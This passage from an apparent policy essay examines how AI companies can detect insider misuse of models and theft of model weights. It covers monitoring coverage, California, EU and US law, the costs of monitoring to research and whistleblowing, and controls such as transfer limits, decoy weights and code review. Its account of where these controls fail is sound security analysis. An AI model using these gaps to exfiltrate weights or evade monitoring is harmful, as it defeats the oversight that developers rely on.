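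This seems to conflict with *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which rates frontier developers as broadly equivalent to RAND's level 3. By the definition above, a level 3 system can probably stop insider threats. Both assessments could be right if level 3 refers to ordinary insiders, but the rating is not evidence that a company can stop an engineer who works with the weights every day.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead requires extra safeguards and security during development for any model that has reached, or that OpenAI expects to reach, its Critical level of capability, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports the principle but describes the details as vague or missing. The essay also notes that an internal model can be riskier than the company's public ones without reaching Critical. One example would be a helpful-only version of a model just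 below that level.

Anthropic plans to go beyond its present security standard in the next year. By 1 July 2027 it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements, and in October it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. The public can't check the whole list because Anthropic has redacted parts of the roadmap.

### Coverage of each source

The table shows how these controls would apply in five situations if a company used all of them competently. Entries marked "Inferred" are based on how a control works rather than on a published account of an employer using it.

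| Source | Can the employer prevent use? | Can it notice at the time? | Can it reconstruct the use later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal models | Yes, except for staff who need them | Sometimes | Usually, if it logged the session |
| Open-weight models on company hardware | Largely, except for approved research (inferred) | Sometimes, though seldom the questions (inferred) | Partly (inferred) |
| Open-weight models on personal or rented hardware | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Rarely, and with investigators' help (inferred) |
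| Personal accounts on managed devices | Largely | Often, though seldom the questions | Partly, with the full text at the provider (inferred) |
| Personal accounts on private devices | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Sometimes, with investigators' help |

**Internal models.** A developer can withdraw access to a model it runs, as OpenAI did in July 2026 with its model for very long tasks, but not from the researchers whose work depends on the model. The entry for noticing is "sometimes" because the monitoring that companies describe is meant mainly to catch misbehaving models. The questions Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's internal tool also seem to have raised no alarm for six weeks. Those questions later became evidence, which supports the last entry, but Anthropic could not reconstruct the session of the employee whose use it hadn't logged.

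**Open-weight models on company hardware.** No developer is known to have publicly reported finding an unapproved open-weight model on its machines, so this whole row is inferred. Software approval should keep such models off most laptops, and a company can restrict who runs what on its clusters. A large model uses a lot of computing power, which should show in a cluster's usage records. An investigator could use those records and any leftover files to find out which model someone ran and when, but they would not contain the conversation unless the company had logged it.

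**Open-weight models on personal or rented hardware.** An employer can't put its software on a machine it doesn't manage, and a cloud company that rents a server to an employee has no duty to report to the employer. This inference is among the safest in the table. The last entry is "rarely" because investigators need a suspect before they can seize a computer or ask for a host's billing records.

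Employers can block and detect the use of **personal accounts on managed devices**. The US Department of Homeland Security blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff, and companies sell software that distinguishes personal accounts from work ones. Whether the employer can also read the questions depends on the tool, since some, such as Canale and Soulis's detector, never read content. The employer's records should at least show when someone visited a service, and investigators could later match those visits to the provider's log.

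**Personal accounts on private devices.** A company can forbid staff to use private accounts for work, but has no technical way to enforce this on a private phone. The best evidence that investigators can recover the conversations is the chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife. Prosecutors quoted its prompts within weeks, though the device he allegedly used has not been made public. However, the prosecutors already had a suspect and a physical device to connect with the account.

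Spending more on monitoring would therefore improve the entries for internal models, company hardware and managed devices, but not the other two rows. Under the substitution argument, those two rows show the employer's real coverage of a careful insider whose task is easy enough for a home computer or an ordinary subscription.

### Legal limits on monitoring staff

OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California law governs much of their monitoring. Employers there can generally monitor their own devices and accounts if they have told staff about it. Since 2023, the California Consumer Privacy Act has given employees of larger companies most of the rights that customers already had, including the right to see the personal information the company holds about them. A record of everything an employee has asked an internal model would contain a lot of personal information.

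Section 980 of California's Labor Code also bars an employer from demanding an employee's password for personal social media, or telling the employee to open such an account in front of a manager. The law's definition of social media includes online accounts in general, so it probably covers a personal chatbot account. An employer investigating misconduct may still request content it reasonably believes is relevant, but it has to ask the employee, who may refuse or may already have deleted the conversation.

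European rules on monitoring company systems are stricter. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for collecting monitoring data and must collect no more than its purpose requires. Consent is seldom a good basis, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. The employer must usually also assess the privacy risks in writing before starting systematic monitoring. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, also has a say in whether a company introduces monitoring technology.

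In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Romania in the case of Bogdan Bărbulescu, whose employer had read private messages he sent from a work messaging account. The Romanian courts had not properly examined whether the company told him in advance how far its monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. Employers can still read messages on their own systems, but they must give clear notice and have a good reason.

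The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings extra duties for the companies that make and use them. Anthropic's planned system for searching staff logs for signs of an insider could well fall into this class if the company used it on employees in the EU.

None of these controls gives an employer access to a conversation stored by another AI provider. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars a provider from giving the content of a customer's communications to a private party, even one with a civil subpoena. The act dates from 1986, and how it applies to conversations with an AI model isn't fully settled. An employer can sue the employee and ask the court to order them to hand over their chats, but that takes time, and the employer has to know enough to bring a case.

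Criminal investigators have stronger powers. They can normally use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as the customer's name, payment method and times of use. To read the conversations, they generally need a search warrant, which requires a judge to find probable cause that the conversations contain evidence of a crime. While they apply, investigators can tell the provider to preserve what it has for 90 days, renewable for another 90. OpenAI and Anthropic normally remove a deleted conversation within 30 days, so an employer that spends two months on a private inquiry may lose evidence it could have saved by calling the police earlier.

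### What close monitoring costs

Safety research needs both helpful-only and open-weight models, so a ban would hinder that research even though it would be the simplest way to stop misuse. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes model versions that researchers fine-tune on dual-use data, such as biological data, to learn how dangerous a model could become after release. These tests are particularly useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. If a company made these versions very hard to use, it might know less about its own products.

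As a middle course, a lab could grant access for a limited time and a stated purpose, as Anthropic planned in 2024 for model weights. An employee who needed a helpful-only model for one set of tests would lose access when the tests ended. This would take up some of researchers' time and reduce the number of people who could misuse the model on any given day. It would not stop someone whose legitimate project needed the same abilities as their illegitimate one.

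Security work also takes people away from other tasks. While hardening its defences in 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work. The effort covered far more than insiders, so these figures don't measure the work that insider controls alone require. The effort does show that a developer can make large changes quickly once its leaders decide to.

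Stricter isolation would reduce productivity more. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. It then built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security, largely to find out how much productivity would fall. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. It has not published the loss in productivity, the figure that would best help other developers decide whether to do the same.

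Loss of trust is harder to measure. Martin and Mercer argue that high trust benefits an organisation in many ways besides reducing insider risk, and the CERT guide recommends positive incentives alongside monitoring. Employees who feel their company treats everyone as a suspect may be less inclined to mention a worrying colleague. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests surveying staff before tightening security, and supporting those under the greatest pressure. These sources do not measure how much monitoring it takes to damage trust, so a company would have to find that out from its own staff.

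The most serious drawback of these controls is that they could hinder whistleblowing. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted by DT Next. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to launch on time. The newspaper saw the messages, and its sources were not authorised to speak publicly. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

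A system that searches for "concerning behavior by insiders" could have trouble telling those employees from spies. Somebody collecting evidence of a safety failure may open documents outside their usual work and save copies, much as a thief would. If the people who review its alerts report to the executives under criticism, those executives could use the system to find their critics. Staff might then keep quiet, and the company would lose the kind of warning that OpenAI's employees gave.

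Anthropic has some protections for staff who raise concerns. Under its policy, staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promises to protect anyone who does from retaliation. At least one recipient of the reports is an executive who doesn't answer to the officer in charge of the policy. The company also won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53 legally protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. A developer could go further by letting an independent body see how it uses insider alerts and how many of them concern people who had recently complained.

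### Protecting the asset itself

An insider who wants to steal model weights has to access them and then get them out of the company, whichever AI system gave the advice. Controls at those two points work even if the employer knows nothing about the insider's AI use. They also intrude less on staff, because the company can closely watch a few valuable systems without reading everyone's conversations.

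ai.rud.is lists the ten weight-protection controls in Anthropic's August report. They include approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. An AI model can explain to an insider what two-person approval is, but it can't be the second person. The insider still has to persuade or deceive a colleague, and that colleague is another chance for the company to learn that something is wrong.

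Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are very large. If a company let at most 10 gigabytes a day (an invented figure) leave the system holding a 2,000-gigabyte model, copying the whole model out would take 200 days. Good advice might help an insider begin sooner, but the limit would still give the security team more than six months to notice.

The same limit would not protect a short document. A page describing a new training method may be very valuable to a competitor, and an employee can memorize it. Limits on data transfers also don't protect conversations, which the recorder at OpenAI was allegedly meant to capture. For small secrets, a company has to rely more on restricting who learns them, so the finding that OpenAI staff with code access could see details of many unrelated projects points to a real weakness.

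Employers can use decoys to detect someone looking for an asset. Anthropic planned in 2024 to set out fake model weights and monitor who accessed them. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a flagged question to a chatbot, which usually comes from somebody doing their job. Decoys would probably work best on people exploring unfamiliar systems, because an engineer who already knows where the real weights are might never come across one.

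Sabotage needs different protection, since the insider changes something instead of taking it. Reviewing code changes before they take effect can catch a harmful one regardless of who or what wrote it. Anthropic already reviews infrastructure changes automatically, and in 2024 it planned to require review by its security team as well. The reviewer has to understand the change, which becomes harder as insiders get help from better models.

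That last problem applies to every control on the asset to some degree. A stronger model can help an insider find faults in the controls. Hacktron's researchers, for example, found faults in OpenAI's systems once they had a stronger model. Employers can use the same models to look for faults first. Since it developed Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to search for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it runs training and evaluations. It probably has an advantage over insiders as long as its internal models are better than any they could run elsewhere and it fixes the weaknesses it finds.

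Anthropic expects stealing model weights to become relatively more attractive as it closes off other routes to its models' abilities, for instance by checking customers more carefully. Insiders with authorised access to the weights are among the people best placed to steal them, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover this group.

Asset controls are least useful when the harm falls on somebody outside the company. They still apply if an employee plans an attack on a hospital with the company's helpful-only model, because the model is an asset that access limits and logs can protect. But an employee who plans the same attack at home with an open-weight model needs nothing that belongs to the employer, so the hospital has to rely on its own defences and the police.
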